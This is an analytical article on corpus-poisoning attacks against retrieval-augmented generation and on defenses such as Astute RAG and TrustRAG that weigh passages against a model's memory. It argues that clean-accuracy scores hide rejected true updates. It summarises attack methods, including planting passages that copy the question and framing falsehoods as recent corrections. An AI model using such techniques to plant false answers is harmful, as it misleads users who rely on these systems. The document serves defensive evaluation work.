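# What poisoning defenses for retrieval-augmented generation cost in accuracy on clean documents, and how tests miss it

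## Poisoned documents, defenses that consult the model's memory, and clean accuracy

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up passages in a document collection, and a large language model uses them to answer a question. Search engines that show AI-written summaries above their results work this way, as do many company assistants that answer from internal files. Anyone who can add text to the collection can try to change the answers. Researchers call this corpus poisoning and have published many defenses against it. Some of these defenses compare the retrieved passages with what the model learned in training and treat the ones that conflict with it as suspect. A true passage about a recent change also conflicts with what the model learned, so these defenses may discard documents the system needs.

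### From question to answer

A RAG system has three parts: a collection of texts, a retriever and a language model. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works in two steps. First, the retriever turns the question and every text in the collection into vectors, lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts are close in meaning, and picks the k texts most similar to the question. Second, software puts those texts and the question into a prompt, and the model writes an answer. In symbols, the answer is LLM(q, E(q, D)), where q is the question, D the collection and E(q, D) the k retrieved texts. A common choice is k = 5. One collection that Zou and colleagues used, built from Wikipedia for a benchmark called Natural Questions, holds 2,681,468 texts. With k = 5, the model sees only five of them for each question, and the basic design does not check whether those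 five are true.

The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which distinguishes two kinds of memory. Parametric memory is in the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Non-parametric memory is the collection, which its owner can edit at any time. A model's parametric knowledge, or simply its memory, is what it can answer from training alone, with no retrieved passages.

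People use RAG to bring in private or specialist documents and to reduce invented answers, but above all to supply facts newer than the model. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leaders whose offices had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked the same model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" using Wikipedia snapshots from each year. With the 2016 snapshot, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 snapshot, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. Accuracy fell to 12% for 2016 leaders with the 2018 snapshot and 4% for 2018 leaders with the 2016 snapshot. The test was small and the model was tiny by present standards, but the results show that changing the documents changes the answers without retraining. *ShieldRAG* (2026), a recent defense paper, puts delays in updating a model's knowledge first among the problems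 that RAG addresses.

### Planting false passages

In Zou and colleagues' attack, the attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, writes a few passages supporting that answer, and gets them into the collection. An outsider might edit a Wikipedia page or put up a website, and an insider might add a file to a company's records. The retriever must rank a planted passage among the top k, and the model must give the wrong answer after reading it. To produce the wrong answer, the attacker has a language model write about 30 words supporting the false claim. To get the passage retrieved, the attacker copies the question onto the front of it, since no text resembles a question more than the question itself.

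In early 2024, this crude recipe was tested with five planted passages per question, on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer on 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. This result, still cited as "over 90%", is specific to the models and collections of that time. Zhang, Xin and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), measured the same attack at 62% on Natural Questions and 81% on HotpotQA. When they added more correct passages to the collections, the figures dropped to 11% and 20%. The likely reason, given in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), is that the attack works only when planted passages outnumber correct ones among those retrieved. Five planted passages can meet this condition by filling all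 five retrieved places.

Newer models are still vulnerable. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) limited the attacker to one passage and tested five ways of writing it. Against GPT-5.5, a passage that merely asserted the false answer succeeded on 30 to 46% of questions, depending on the benchmark. The passage that worked best against this model on every benchmark was worded like a true correction, presenting the false answer as a recent update and the correct answer as out of date. It succeeded on 69 to 91% of questions.

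### A new chief executive

An invented example shows why this matters for defense. Ruth Amsel was chief executive of Tarnholt Ferries for nine years, until the board replaced her with Ivo Lanner last month. A language model that finished training in the spring, before the change, still has Amsel in its memory as chief executive. When somebody asks who runs the company, the retriever finds last month's news, and the model reads it and correctly answers "Lanner".

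Now an attacker plants a passage claiming that Carl Weems, who has never worked there, is the chief executive. The retriever may also return an old company profile that nobody took down. The three kinds of passage compare with the model's memory as follows.

| Retrieved passage | Name it gives | Agrees with memory (Amsel)? | True today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company profile, two years old | Amsel | Yes | No |
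| News report from last month | Lanner | No | Yes |
| Planted passage | Weems | No | No |

A test of agreement puts the news report and the planted passage in the same bin. It also lets the stale profile through.

The passages are hard to tell apart by their wording. The sample false passage that Zou and colleagues print, written to make a model name Tim Cook as head of OpenAI, begins "In 2024, OpenAI witnessed a surprising leadership change". In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) cite later attacks that use phrases like "the latest data confirms", and note that such text has the surface form of a legitimate restatement. According to *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), the poisoning literature treats recency only as an attack technique. Other evidence could distinguish Lanner from Weems, such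 as who published the passage and how many independent outlets carry the same name. A date printed in the passage is weak evidence, because the attacker can print one too.

### Defenses with and without the model's memory

A knowledge-consistency defense judges retrieved passages partly by whether they agree with the model's memory. This is sensible because an attacker who can write anything into the collection still cannot change the model's weights, where that memory is stored. If the question concerns a fact that has been stable for years, memory will often contain the right answer and so expose the planted one. The two defenses of this kind that matter most here are *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) and *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Both have the model write down relevant information from memory and weigh it against the passages.

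A knowledge conflict occurs when the model's memory and the retrieved passages give different answers. Wang and colleagues found conflicts in 19.2% of about 1,000 questions from four standard benchmarks, using Google Search as the retriever and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model. Memory was right in 47.4% of the conflicts and the retrieved text in the other 52.6%, so knowing that the two disagreed was almost no help in deciding which to believe. Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to combine the two sources with care, which seems right for an ordinary mix of questions. But on a set made up entirely of cases like Tarnholt Ferries, memory would be wrong in every conflict.

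Other families of defense leave memory out of it.

- Voting: Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, have the model answer separately from small groups of passages and keep what enough of the answers share, which limits the influence of any one planted passage but fails once planted passages are the majority.
- Clustering: Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, remove passages that resemble one another too closely, because an attacker tends to write several versions of the same lie (honest reports of a single event can look alike as well).
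- Tracing: Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start from a wrong answer that a user has reported and work back to the texts in the collection that caused it.

Xiang and colleagues exclude the model's memory because they assume, in a footnote, that it is unavailable or unreliable, since otherwise there would be no need to retrieve anything. This assumption is perhaps too strict, because a deployed system usually retrieves for every question, including those its model could answer unaided. But it does show the difficulty with knowledge-consistency defenses, which rely on the model's memory even though the system's owner added retrieval because that memory was not enough.

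### What the tests count

Papers on these defenses nearly always report the attack success rate, the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. It is usually scored by searching the output for the attacker's string, here "Weems". A refusal then counts as a failed attack, so a defense that declines most questions can have a rate near zero. An answer that mentions Weems only to reject the claim counts as a successful attack. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured this second error by running an adapted TrustRAG on 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 of the outputs, but a language model used as a judge classified only 11 as endorsing it. Even when scored accurately, the attack success rate covers only attacked questions.

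Clean accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly when the collection holds no planted passages. The natural comparison is with undefended RAG, the same system without the defense, which some papers call Vanilla RAG. Xiang and colleagues report 71% clean accuracy for their voting defense on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, compared with 69% without the defense. Zhou and colleagues define the goal as minimizing the attack success rate while keeping accuracy above a threshold. They warn that without that threshold, a system could escape every attack by refusing to answer.

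How informative clean accuracy is depends on the test questions. One way to judge the questions is the No RAG baseline, the model's accuracy on them without retrieval. When that baseline is high, the model can answer most of the questions from memory, so a defense could ignore the retrieved passages and lose little accuracy.

It also matters whether the answers have changed. A static question is one whose correct answer has not changed since the model was trained, while an update question is one whose answer has changed since then, so the model's memory holds the old answer. The label also depends on the model, so who heads Tarnholt Ferries may well be a static question for a model trained next year. Scoring an update question requires a rule for documents of different ages. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) gives a workable one,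 which is that the correct answer is the latest value that still holds on the date in question.

A defense can lose a true update at two points, and each needs its own measure. The passage false-rejection rate is the share of legitimate passages that the defense removes or disregards. The answer false-rejection rate is the share of questions that the defended system gets wrong or declines to answer, among those that undefended RAG answers correctly from a clean collection. The two rates can differ a lot. If five reports name Lanner and the defense drops one, the system can still give the right answer, but not if the defense drops the only report. Both rates also depend on the operating point, which is the threshold or setting used to run the defense.

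Computing the answer rate requires running the same questions on clean documents with the defense on and off. Dahal and Xiong do this, and repeat it on poisoned documents, which gives four answers per question. But their main measure on the clean pair counts how often the attacker's answer appears. Suppose the defense discards the news about Lanner and the system answers "Amsel". The output does not contain the attacker's answer, "Weems", so the measure doesn't change, even though the defense has turned a right answer into a wrong one.

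Published evaluations seldom report false rejections in any form. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 of them and found that 12 give no false-positive rate, the share of clean documents wrongly flagged, at the operating point in use. An unreported rate is not evidence that a defense rejects clean documents. Astute RAG and TrustRAG may keep true updates, and their clean accuracy might have revealed it if they did not. That depends on whether any figure in the published results would have changed if either defense had answered "Amsel" every time a true report named Lanner.

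## How an average score can rise while true corrections are lost

Clean accuracy would have exposed a defense that kept answering "Amsel" only if enough of the test questions resembled the one about Tarnholt's chief executive. The questions in a clean test fall into four groups, depending on whether the model's memory gives the right answer and whether the retrieved passages support that answer.

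### Four groups of questions

| Group | Memory | Passages | Example question about Tarnholt Ferries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Right | Support the right answer | Which port is its home? (It has never moved.) |
| Memory only | Right | Wrong or off topic | Who founded it? (The retriever returns pages about another ferry line.) |
| Passages only | Wrong or blank | Support the right answer | Who is its chief executive? |
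| Neither | Wrong or blank | Wrong or off topic | How many people sailed with it last Tuesday? |

Sorting takes two steps. The tester first asks the model each question without any passages and compares the reply with the current correct answer. Someone then has to check whether the passages contain that answer. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* automates a check of this kind. Its software searches the results for pages known to contain the answer, and if any are missing, a language model judges whether other results contain the same information. Diagnoses based on this check agreed closely with human reviewers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

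Even an undefended system will miss some passages-only questions, because passages that support the right answer can also include a stale company profile. The same study found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two strongest systems it tested on fast-changing questions, failed mostly after retrieval, when they had the evidence they needed but conflicting pages misled them.

Clean accuracy is a weighted average over the four groups. If w is a group's share of the questions and a is the accuracy within it, then

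clean accuracy = w(both) × a(both) + w(memory only) × a(memory only) + w(passages only) × a(passages only) + w(neither) × a(neither).

Now suppose a defense throws out every passage that contradicts the model's memory. Accuracy stays the same on both-right questions, because memory holds the same answer as the passages. It improves on memory-only questions, and it cannot fall on neither questions, because neither source had the right answer. Accuracy can fall only on passages-only questions, where the defense may reject a passage the model needs to correct its memory.

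Even the passages-only group mixes questions for which the model remembers an old answer, as with Amsel, and questions for which it remembers none, as with a firm it never read about. In the second case, the defense has no remembered answer to set against the passage. A group made up mostly of obscure facts could therefore score well while the defense was discarding updates, which is a reason to count update questions separately within it.

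### One defense, two test sets

In this invented example, the model's memory and the retrieved passages are both right on 55% of the test questions. Only the memory is right on 15%, only the passages are right on 20%, and neither is right on 10%. The defense makes the system much better at ignoring bad passages but noticeably worse at accepting good ones.

| Group | Share | Undefended accuracy | Defended accuracy | Change in group | Effect on average |
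|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55% | 95% | 98% | +3 | +1.65 |
| Memory only | 15% | 40% | 80% | +40 | +6.00 |
| Passages only | 20% | 85% | 65% | −20 | −4.00 |
| Neither | 10% | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| All questions | 100% | 75.75% | 79.40% | | +3.65 |

The undefended average is 52.25 + 6 + 17 + 0.5 = 75.75%, and the defended average is 53.9 + 12 + 13 + 0.5 = 79.4%. A paper that printed only the bottom row would correctly report that the defense improves clean accuracy by 3.65 points. But on passages-only questions, the number of correct answers per 100 falls from 85 to 65, so the defense loses at least 20 of the 85 correct answers, or 24%. The loss may be larger, because the defense could also have corrected some answers in this group that were previously wrong.

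Another test set might contain 25% both-right questions, 5% memory-only, 60% passages-only and 10% neither. If the accuracies within each group stay the same, the undefended average becomes 23.75 + 2 + 51 + 0.5 = 77.25%, and the defended average becomes 24.5 + 4 + 39 + 0.5 = 68%. The same defense now lowers average accuracy by 9.25 points.

The two sets have similar undefended scores, 75.75% and 77.25%, but very different No RAG baselines. The baseline equals the both-right share plus the memory-only share, and it is 70% on the set where the defense looks good and 30% on the set where it looks bad. The passages-only share can be at most 100% minus the baseline, so with a baseline of 70%, at most 30% of the questions could reveal a lost correction.

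A defense that deleted every passage it received would score the same as the No RAG baseline. On the set with 20% passages-only questions, it would score 70%, only 5.75 points below undefended RAG, even though it had rejected every correction in the collection. On the set with 60%, it would score 47.25 points below undefended RAG. Deleting every passage can even raise the score, since on two of the four benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used, the strongest models scored higher without retrieval than with it.

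For this defense, the average rises whenever 3 × w(both) + 40 × w(memory only) is greater than 20 × w(passages only). Each percentage point of memory-only questions in the test set offsets two points of passages-only questions. A benchmark with a poor retriever or a collection full of off-topic pages will contain many memory-only questions, which will make any defense that relies on memory look better than it is.

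Neither of the two main defense papers gives the full breakdown. Wang and colleagues come closer, with separate results for questions on which memory and undefended RAG are both correct, both incorrect or in conflict. But they pool all the conflicts, so their results don't separate the questions that only memory gets right from those that only undefended RAG gets right. Zhou and colleagues give one average score on clean documents for each benchmark and model.

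### Why old benchmarks reveal less each year

When a newer model can answer a passages-only question without retrieval, that question moves into the both-right group, where rejecting the passage does no harm. If the No RAG baseline on the same benchmark climbs from 70% to 95%, the passages-only share can be at most 5%. A defense's 20-point loss in that group then lowers the average by at most one point, which could easily be mistaken for noise.

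Test sets designed to be up to date become less useful in the same way. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail* includes a selection of questions with fast-changing answers from FreshQA, a 2024 benchmark. Without search, the small open model Qwen3-8B answered 26.5% of them correctly, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 42.9% and GPT-5.4 answered 69.4%. Lost corrections can be detected only on questions that a model gets wrong without search, which is at most 73.5% of the set for Qwen3-8B and 30.6% for GPT-5.4. Many of the changes covered by these questions evidently happened before GPT-5.4's training ended.

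The test cannot detect differences between systems on questions that have always been easy. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) tested several systems on simple factual queries. A GPT model that could search but never did scored 100%, as did three systems that searched nearly every time. The same GPT model often failed on trending topics. For example, when asked for the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death, it replied that he was alive.

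Answer keys also become outdated. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) lists questions whose reference answers had expired by 2025. For example, Natural Questions gives "Beijing" as the host of the next Winter Olympics, but the correct answer in 2025 was Milan. If the key for the Tarnholt question still listed "Amsel", a system that used the news and answered "Lanner" would be marked wrong. With a defense that discarded the news, the system would answer "Amsel" again, and clean accuracy would rise because the defense had rejected a true update. Carefully maintained sets can have this problem too. In the study of fast-changing questions, 86% of the annotation errors found arose because the facts had changed.

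The reverse can happen when the document collection is as old as the answer key. A model trained later may have learned the newer answer, while the passages give the older one. Under the old key, the model's learned answer counts as wrong and the passages' answer as right, so a defense that correctly discounts the outdated passage appears to have rejected a correction. Updating the key alone does not fix such a benchmark, because the documents need to come from the same date as the key. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) gathered all its web evidence within two days in July 2025 for this sort of reason.

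### Which mix is representative?

People who build these defenses can fairly reply that the set with 20% passages-only questions may be close to real use, and the set with 60% may be unusual. If so, the defended system gives its users more right answers in total, but it would score poorly on a test full of recent changes because it fails on questions people seldom ask.

Some measurements support this. In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) paid people to judge whether the answers to existing benchmark questions change over time. The annotators judged that they do for around 15% of Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries. For MS-MARCO, drawn from Bing, 13.6% of judgments were "yes" and another 26.4% were "maybe". Pletenev and colleagues used a trained classifier and got 18% for Natural Questions, 10% for HotpotQA and 6% for TriviaQA.

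Many answers that can change have not changed recently. Zhang and Choi checked 476 time-dependent questions and found that 209, or 44%, had acquired a new answer between 2018 and February 2021. Multiplying 15% by 44% suggests that roughly 7% of the answers in Natural Questions changed in a little over two years. This estimate is rough because Zhang and Choi deliberately oversampled questions answered from tables, whose answers change more. Queries about breaking news are rarer still. In *Recency Ranking by Diversification of Result Set*, Styskin, Romanenko and colleagues (2011) estimated that they make up 1 to 2% of a search engine's traffic, though they also found a wider class of queries for which only some users want recent pages.

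But benchmark questions are a filtered sample of what people type. Those that Zhang and Choi labeled all had answers in Wikipedia, which leaves out much of what is local, commercial or new. When Pletenev and colleagues collected factual questions that people had asked an AI chat assistant, most had answers that change over time, and the team had to generate 1,449 questions with stable answers to balance the set. That majority is far above 15%, but it isn't an estimate for the public at large, because the collected questions came from internal testing of one product and the label was broad enough to include "How old is Mike Tyson?". Plain factual questions may also be a poor sample of overall use. They made up only 19.3% of *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of prompts to models with web search.

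Passages-only questions can also arise when nothing has changed. The contents of a company's internal files were probably never in the model's training data, so an assistant that answers from them will constantly get passages-only questions, even if no file has changed in years. How much a defense harms such a system depends on whether the model declines to answer or gives a wrong answer.

The defenders' reply is also weak because many systems retrieve for only some questions, and the defense runs only on those, which are not a random sample. According to Search Engine Land, reporting on 17 months of usage data from the marketing firm Semrush, ChatGPT answers from trained knowledge by default and searches when the user wants sources, the question concerns recent events or the model lacks confidence. Pletenev and colleagues tested an earlier model, GPT-4o, on 400 questions and found that whether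 the answer changes over time predicted a search more than twice as well as any measure of the model's uncertainty. If a system answers the easy, stable questions from memory, the questions left for the defense will include a larger share of passages-only questions than the traffic as a whole.

A model's search rate doesn't reliably show how often prompts need fresh facts, because models search at very different rates when given the same prompts. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed chat histories donated by 613 people. ChatGPT had searched the web in 42,273 of 690,754 exchanges, about 6%, and the rate was rising. When the team sent the same 1,000 prompts to different models, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. Half the prompts had originally triggered a search, so neither figure describes ordinary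 traffic. Searching also didn't always help. On the prompts GPT-5.3-chat had chosen to search, its average factuality score fell from 3.50 to 2.81 out of 5 without search, while Claude's rose slightly, from 3.29 to 3.41.

Search rates also change for reasons that have little to do with users. In Semrush data reported in MediaPost's *search fills the gaps for ai chat*, the share of ChatGPT sessions with search enabled varied between 15% and 66.3%. Wording has an effect too. The question "Who runs Tarnholt Ferries?" has no time cue such as "2025" or "recent". In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 98 to 99% of the questions beyond their knowledge when the text contained such a cue, but for only 77 to 82% when it did not.

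These studies measure whether an answer can change, whether users want new pages, or whether a system searched. All of these are related to how often the model's memory is wrong while the retrieved passages are right, but none of the studies reports that rate. To measure it, an operator would draw a random sample of logged questions that reached the retriever and establish the correct answer to each as of the day it was asked. The operator would then run the model without passages, check the passages the system had retrieved, and count how often both were right, only memory was right, only the passages were right, or neither was. For questions where only the passages were right, it would help to note whether memory held an outdated answer, some other wrong answer, or none.

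The count would hold for one system at one time. Installing a newer model shrinks the passages-only share, which then grows again each month after that model's training ends. An encyclopedia assistant and a newsroom assistant would presumably get very different counts from the same model. There is probably no single representative mix, so a paper is more useful if it publishes the accuracy within each group, which readers can combine with their own shares. This assumes that accuracy within a group carries over from the test to the reader's system, and it may not if one group is mostly obscure facts and the other mostly updates. Still, it gives a far better first estimate than an average based on another system's mix. An operator with 40% both-right questions, 10% memory-only, 40% passages-only and 10% neither could work out that the defense in the example, advertised as a gain of 3.65 points,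 would lower that system's score by 2.8 points.

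## Astute RAG: how it weighs memory against documents, and what its tests covered

Wang and colleagues released Astute RAG in October 2024 and published it at the main computational linguistics conference in July 2025. They designed it to handle what they call imperfect retrieval, a broader problem than poisoning that covers any irrelevant, misleading or malicious passages. The method has no step that looks for an attack. It uses only prompts and needs no training, so it works even with models available only as an online service.

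### From memory passage to final answer

Suppose somebody asks who runs Tarnholt Ferries, and the retriever returns ten passages. One is last month's report naming Lanner, two are old company profiles naming Amsel, and seven are about other things.

Before the model sees any of the retrieved documents, it writes a passage from memory. The prompt asks for accurate and relevant information, and tells the model to reply "I don't know" if it is uncertain. A setting caps the number of memory passages, and the default is one. In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues say they kept the cap small partly to limit the influence of memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.69 passages per question, so it wrote one for about 69% of the questions and declined for the rest.

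Declining to write a memory passage helps when the model never learned a fact. It does little for the Tarnholt question, because the model learned about Amsel before she was replaced. Ordinary mistakes also get through. Without documents, Claude answered only 54.5% of the test questions correctly, but it wrote memory passages for 69%. At least 14% of the questions therefore got a memory passage even though Claude answered them wrongly on its own.

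Next, software joins the memory passage to the retrieved ones. In the paper's notation, D₀ = E ⊕ I, where E is the list of retrieved passages, I is the list of memory passages, and ⊕ joins them. Each passage also gets a label showing whether it came from memory or retrieval. The label has no date, so the news report and the two old profiles get the same one. Removing the labels lowered accuracy from 59.2% to 58.6% in a test whose scores match those for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

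The model then sorts the eleven passages, with instructions to merge those that agree into one summary, keep conflicting accounts apart, and leave out anything irrelevant. Here the two profiles and the memory passage form one group, for Amsel, and the news report alone forms another, for Lanner. The sorting can run several times, and in each round the model gets both the original passages and its latest summary. By default it runs once, in the same prompt as the final step, so the whole method takes two calls to the model.

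In the final step, the model proposes an answer for each group, gives it a confidence score "based on the credibility and agreement of the information", and picks the best-supported one. Wang and colleagues intend the comparison to cover the source of the information, confirmation across sources, frequency and thoroughness. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), which later ran the method on a test set called RAMDocs, adds the model's own confidence to this list.

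The true update is most likely to lose here. Amsel leads by three passages to one and has support from both the model's memory and the web. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may well have learned about Amsel from the same old profiles, in which case the same evidence is counted twice.

None of the prompts mentions dates or the possibility that a fact has changed. A capable model could still get the answer right. If the news report states that Lanner replaced Amsel, that explains why the old profiles name Amsel, but nothing in the profiles would explain the report. However, the model has to make this inference without being prompted to, and an attacker could write the same sentence about Weems.

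### Jason Lee and Jack Nicholson

In the first of Wang and colleagues' two examples, the question is who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. Claude's memory passage gives the wrong actor, Zachary Levi. Of the ten retrieved passages, four name Jason Lee, five are irrelevant, and one is muddled and is grouped with the memory passage in support of Levi. The model gives Lee a confidence of 95% because several sources confirm the name. It gives Levi 25%, citing the conflict between its own memory and the external sources. Its final answer, Jason Lee, is correct.

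So documents can override memory in Astute RAG, and the model can recognize that its own passage is the mistaken one. But four passages supported Lee and two supported Levi, counting the memory passage. Claude had also misremembered the casting, which never changed. In the Tarnholt case, by contrast, one passage supports the true answer and three contradict it.

The second example is closer to that. Asked who won the Oscar for best actor in the year *Titanic* was nominated, Claude answers Jack Nicholson from memory, and one retrieved passage also names him. The other passages are off topic or about other aspects of the awards. Claude gives Nicholson a confidence of 100%, on the grounds that its memory agrees with a reliable external source. The answer is right, but the same reasoning would support Amsel, since her old company profile also agrees with memory and comes from a source that looks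 reliable.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model check the intermediate steps. It judged the sorting correct in 98.2% of cases and the confidence scores correct in 95.0%. The judge's instructions limit the confidence check to the sorted passages and include a caveat that correct steps don't guarantee a correct answer. A high score for Amsel could therefore pass both checks, because three passages support her.

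### A thousand questions from four benchmarks

The main test used 1,042 short questions. Judging by the exact scores in the paper's first version, 295 came from Natural Questions (NQ), 283 from TriviaQA, 286 from BioASQ (biomedical questions) and 178 from PopQA (questions about obscure people, places and works). For each question, Wang and colleagues ran a Google search, took the first ten websites they could open, and extracted the paragraph that matched Google's snippet. An answer counted as correct if it contained the benchmark's reference answer. None of the passages was planted, so the test measured clean accuracy on ordinary, rather messy search results.

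Each cell below gives accuracy in percent for No RAG, undefended RAG and Astute RAG, in that order.

| Model | NQ | TriviaQA | BioASQ | PopQA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.1 / 44.4 / 52.2 | 82.0 / 76.7 / 84.1 | 50.4 / 58.0 / 60.1 | 29.8 / 36.0 / 44.4 | 54.5 / 55.5 / 61.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44.8 / 42.7 / 50.2 | 80.2 / 76.0 / 81.6 | 45.8 / 55.2 / 58.0 | 25.3 / 33.7 / 40.5 | 51.3 / 53.7 / 59.2 |
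| Mistral-Large | 46.8 / 43.1 / 50.2 | 79.5 / 77.4 / 82.7 | 43.7 / 55.9 / 58.4 | 24.7 / 36.0 / 42.1 | 51.1 / 54.7 / 59.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 29.8 / 39.3 / 42.7 | 67.8 / 66.8 / 73.9 | 34.3 / 49.0 / 49.3 | 23.0 / 32.6 / 32.6 | 40.2 / 48.3 / 51.3 |

Astute RAG has the best overall score of the three for every model. With Claude, it answered 643 questions correctly, compared with 578 for undefended RAG and 568 for No RAG. Extra rounds of sorting raised Claude's score slightly, to 62.9% with three rounds. Astute RAG also beat undefended RAG on ASQA, a benchmark with longer answers. All four models date from 2024, and today's models presumably know more of the answers and might weigh the passages differently.

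The weakest results are for Mistral-Nemo, the smallest model. On PopQA it answered 58 of 178 questions correctly with or without Astute RAG, and on BioASQ it gained one correct answer. Its largest gain was on TriviaQA, the only benchmark where it did better from memory than with undefended RAG. On PopQA, Astute RAG may have left every right answer right and every wrong answer wrong, or it may have corrected some answers and made equally many others wrong. Wang and colleagues warn that the method depends on models that follow instructions and reason well.

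A defense loses little accuracy on these questions by discarding its documents. Deleting every passage would have lowered Claude's score from 55.5% to 54.5%, a net loss of ten questions out of 1,042. This is partly because roughly 70% of the retrieved passages did not contain the answer. Half the PopQA questions and about a third of the NQ questions had no passage that contained it. When no passage has the answer, a method can only gain by turning to memory.

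A comparison with simpler methods on Gemini suggests that memory contributed much of the improvement. When the model only dropped irrelevant retrieved passages, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 54.8%. Giving it a memory passage to consider as well added 3.1 points, bringing accuracy to 57.9%, and the full method reached 59.2%, a total gain of 5.5 points. The memory passage needs to be compared with the retrieved ones to be useful, though. The method from *Generate rather than Retrieve* (2022), which Wang and colleagues adapted for their first step, adds memory passages without this comparison, and it scored only 54.7%.

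### A test in which every passage was unhelpful

To test a worst case, Wang and colleagues used RGB, a benchmark that Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. For each question, they gave Claude five passages, none of which contained the answer. Undefended RAG scored more than 50 points below No RAG. Only Astute RAG came close to the No RAG score, while the other defenses recovered some of the loss.

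This is good evidence that Astute RAG can ignore distracting pages, but it doesn't show how the method handles updates, because the best possible strategy in this test is to disregard every passage and answer from memory.

Chen and colleagues define the passages as relevant to the question but lacking the answer, rather than as false. For a question about the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, such a passage might report on the 2021 prize. RGB has a separate part in which the researchers edited passages to contain errors, which is closer to poisoning, but Wang and colleagues used the part on noise.

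RGB has also become outdated as a benchmark. Chen and colleagues wrote its questions from the latest news so that models could not answer them from memory. About a year later, Claude scored more than 50 points higher without RAG than with it, so it could answer more than half of the questions with no documents.

### How 200 conflicts came out

Wang and colleagues compared Claude's answers with and without documents, and counted a conflict when exactly one of the two was right. Conflicts occurred in 200 of the 1,042 questions (19.2%). Memory was right in about 95 of them (47.4%) and the documents in about 105 (52.6%). These counts fit the overall scores, in which undefended RAG answered exactly ten more questions correctly than No RAG.

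Astute RAG answered correctly in about 80% of the conflicts, or about 160 of 200. Undefended RAG was right in 105 by definition, and always trusting memory would have been right in 95. The conflicts account for about 55 of the 65 correct answers that Astute RAG gained over undefended RAG.

But the 80% pools both kinds of conflict. About 40 conflicts came out wrong, and these could all be questions where memory was right, all questions where the documents were right, or any mixture. Let x be the share of errors when the documents were right and y the share when memory was right. Then

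0.526x + 0.474y = 0.20.

If y is 0, x is 0.20 / 0.526, or about 38%. If x is 0, y is about 42%. Astute RAG could therefore have overridden the documents in 0 to about 38% of the conflicts in which they were right.

| Possible split of the errors | Right when documents were right (of 105) | Right when memory was right (of 95) | Total right (of 200) | Correct documents overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
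| All errors where memory was right | 105 | 55 | 160 | 0% |
| Errors spread evenly | 84 | 76 | 160 | 20% |
| All errors where documents were right | 65 | 95 | 160 | 38% |

All three rows have the same overall accuracy, 61.7%, but an operator who needs the system to accept corrections would find the first row excellent and the last alarming.

The upper limit is approximate because "approximately 80%" is rounded. At 78% the limit would be about 42%, and at 82% about 34%. Some errors may also have had nothing to do with memory, since the model could have declined to answer or followed a different passage that was wrong.

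The same counts give a rough range for the answer false-rejection rate. Undefended RAG answered 578 questions correctly, 105 of them in conflicts and 473 where memory was also right. If Astute RAG still answered all 473 correctly, it lost between 0 and 40 of the 578, a rate of 0 to 7%. The rate is modest even under the worst split of the conflicts because memory and documents agreed on most of the 578 questions.

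Wang and colleagues also grouped the questions by the share of retrieved passages containing the right answer. Astute RAG did better than undefended RAG at every level, including the highest, where its lead would probably have disappeared if it often overrode well-supported documents. This is reassuring for cases like Jason Lee's, where several passages support the right answer, but less so for a change that happened last week, when one or two reports may contradict years of older pages.

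### No test isolated changed facts

Claude could not correctly answer 45.5% of the test questions from memory, or 70.2% of those from PopQA. But few of the questions it missed seem to have been update questions.

PopQA's source paper, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), lists the dataset's 16 question types, which ask for such things as a person's father or place of birth, the author of a book, or the director of a film. The answers to a few types, including occupation and religion, could change, but most cannot. The questions are hard because their subjects are obscure. Without retrieval, a version of GPT-3 answered 19% of the 4,000 least popular questions correctly.

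The age of the answer keys is a bigger obstacle. NQ dates from 2018 and 2019, TriviaQA from 2017 and PopQA from 2022, while the version of Claude is from June 2024. If an answer changed after Claude's training, the key would still list the old one, as in the Tarnholt example. When Claude's memory conflicted with a document that gave the new answer, the scoring would then count the memory as right and rejecting the document as correct.

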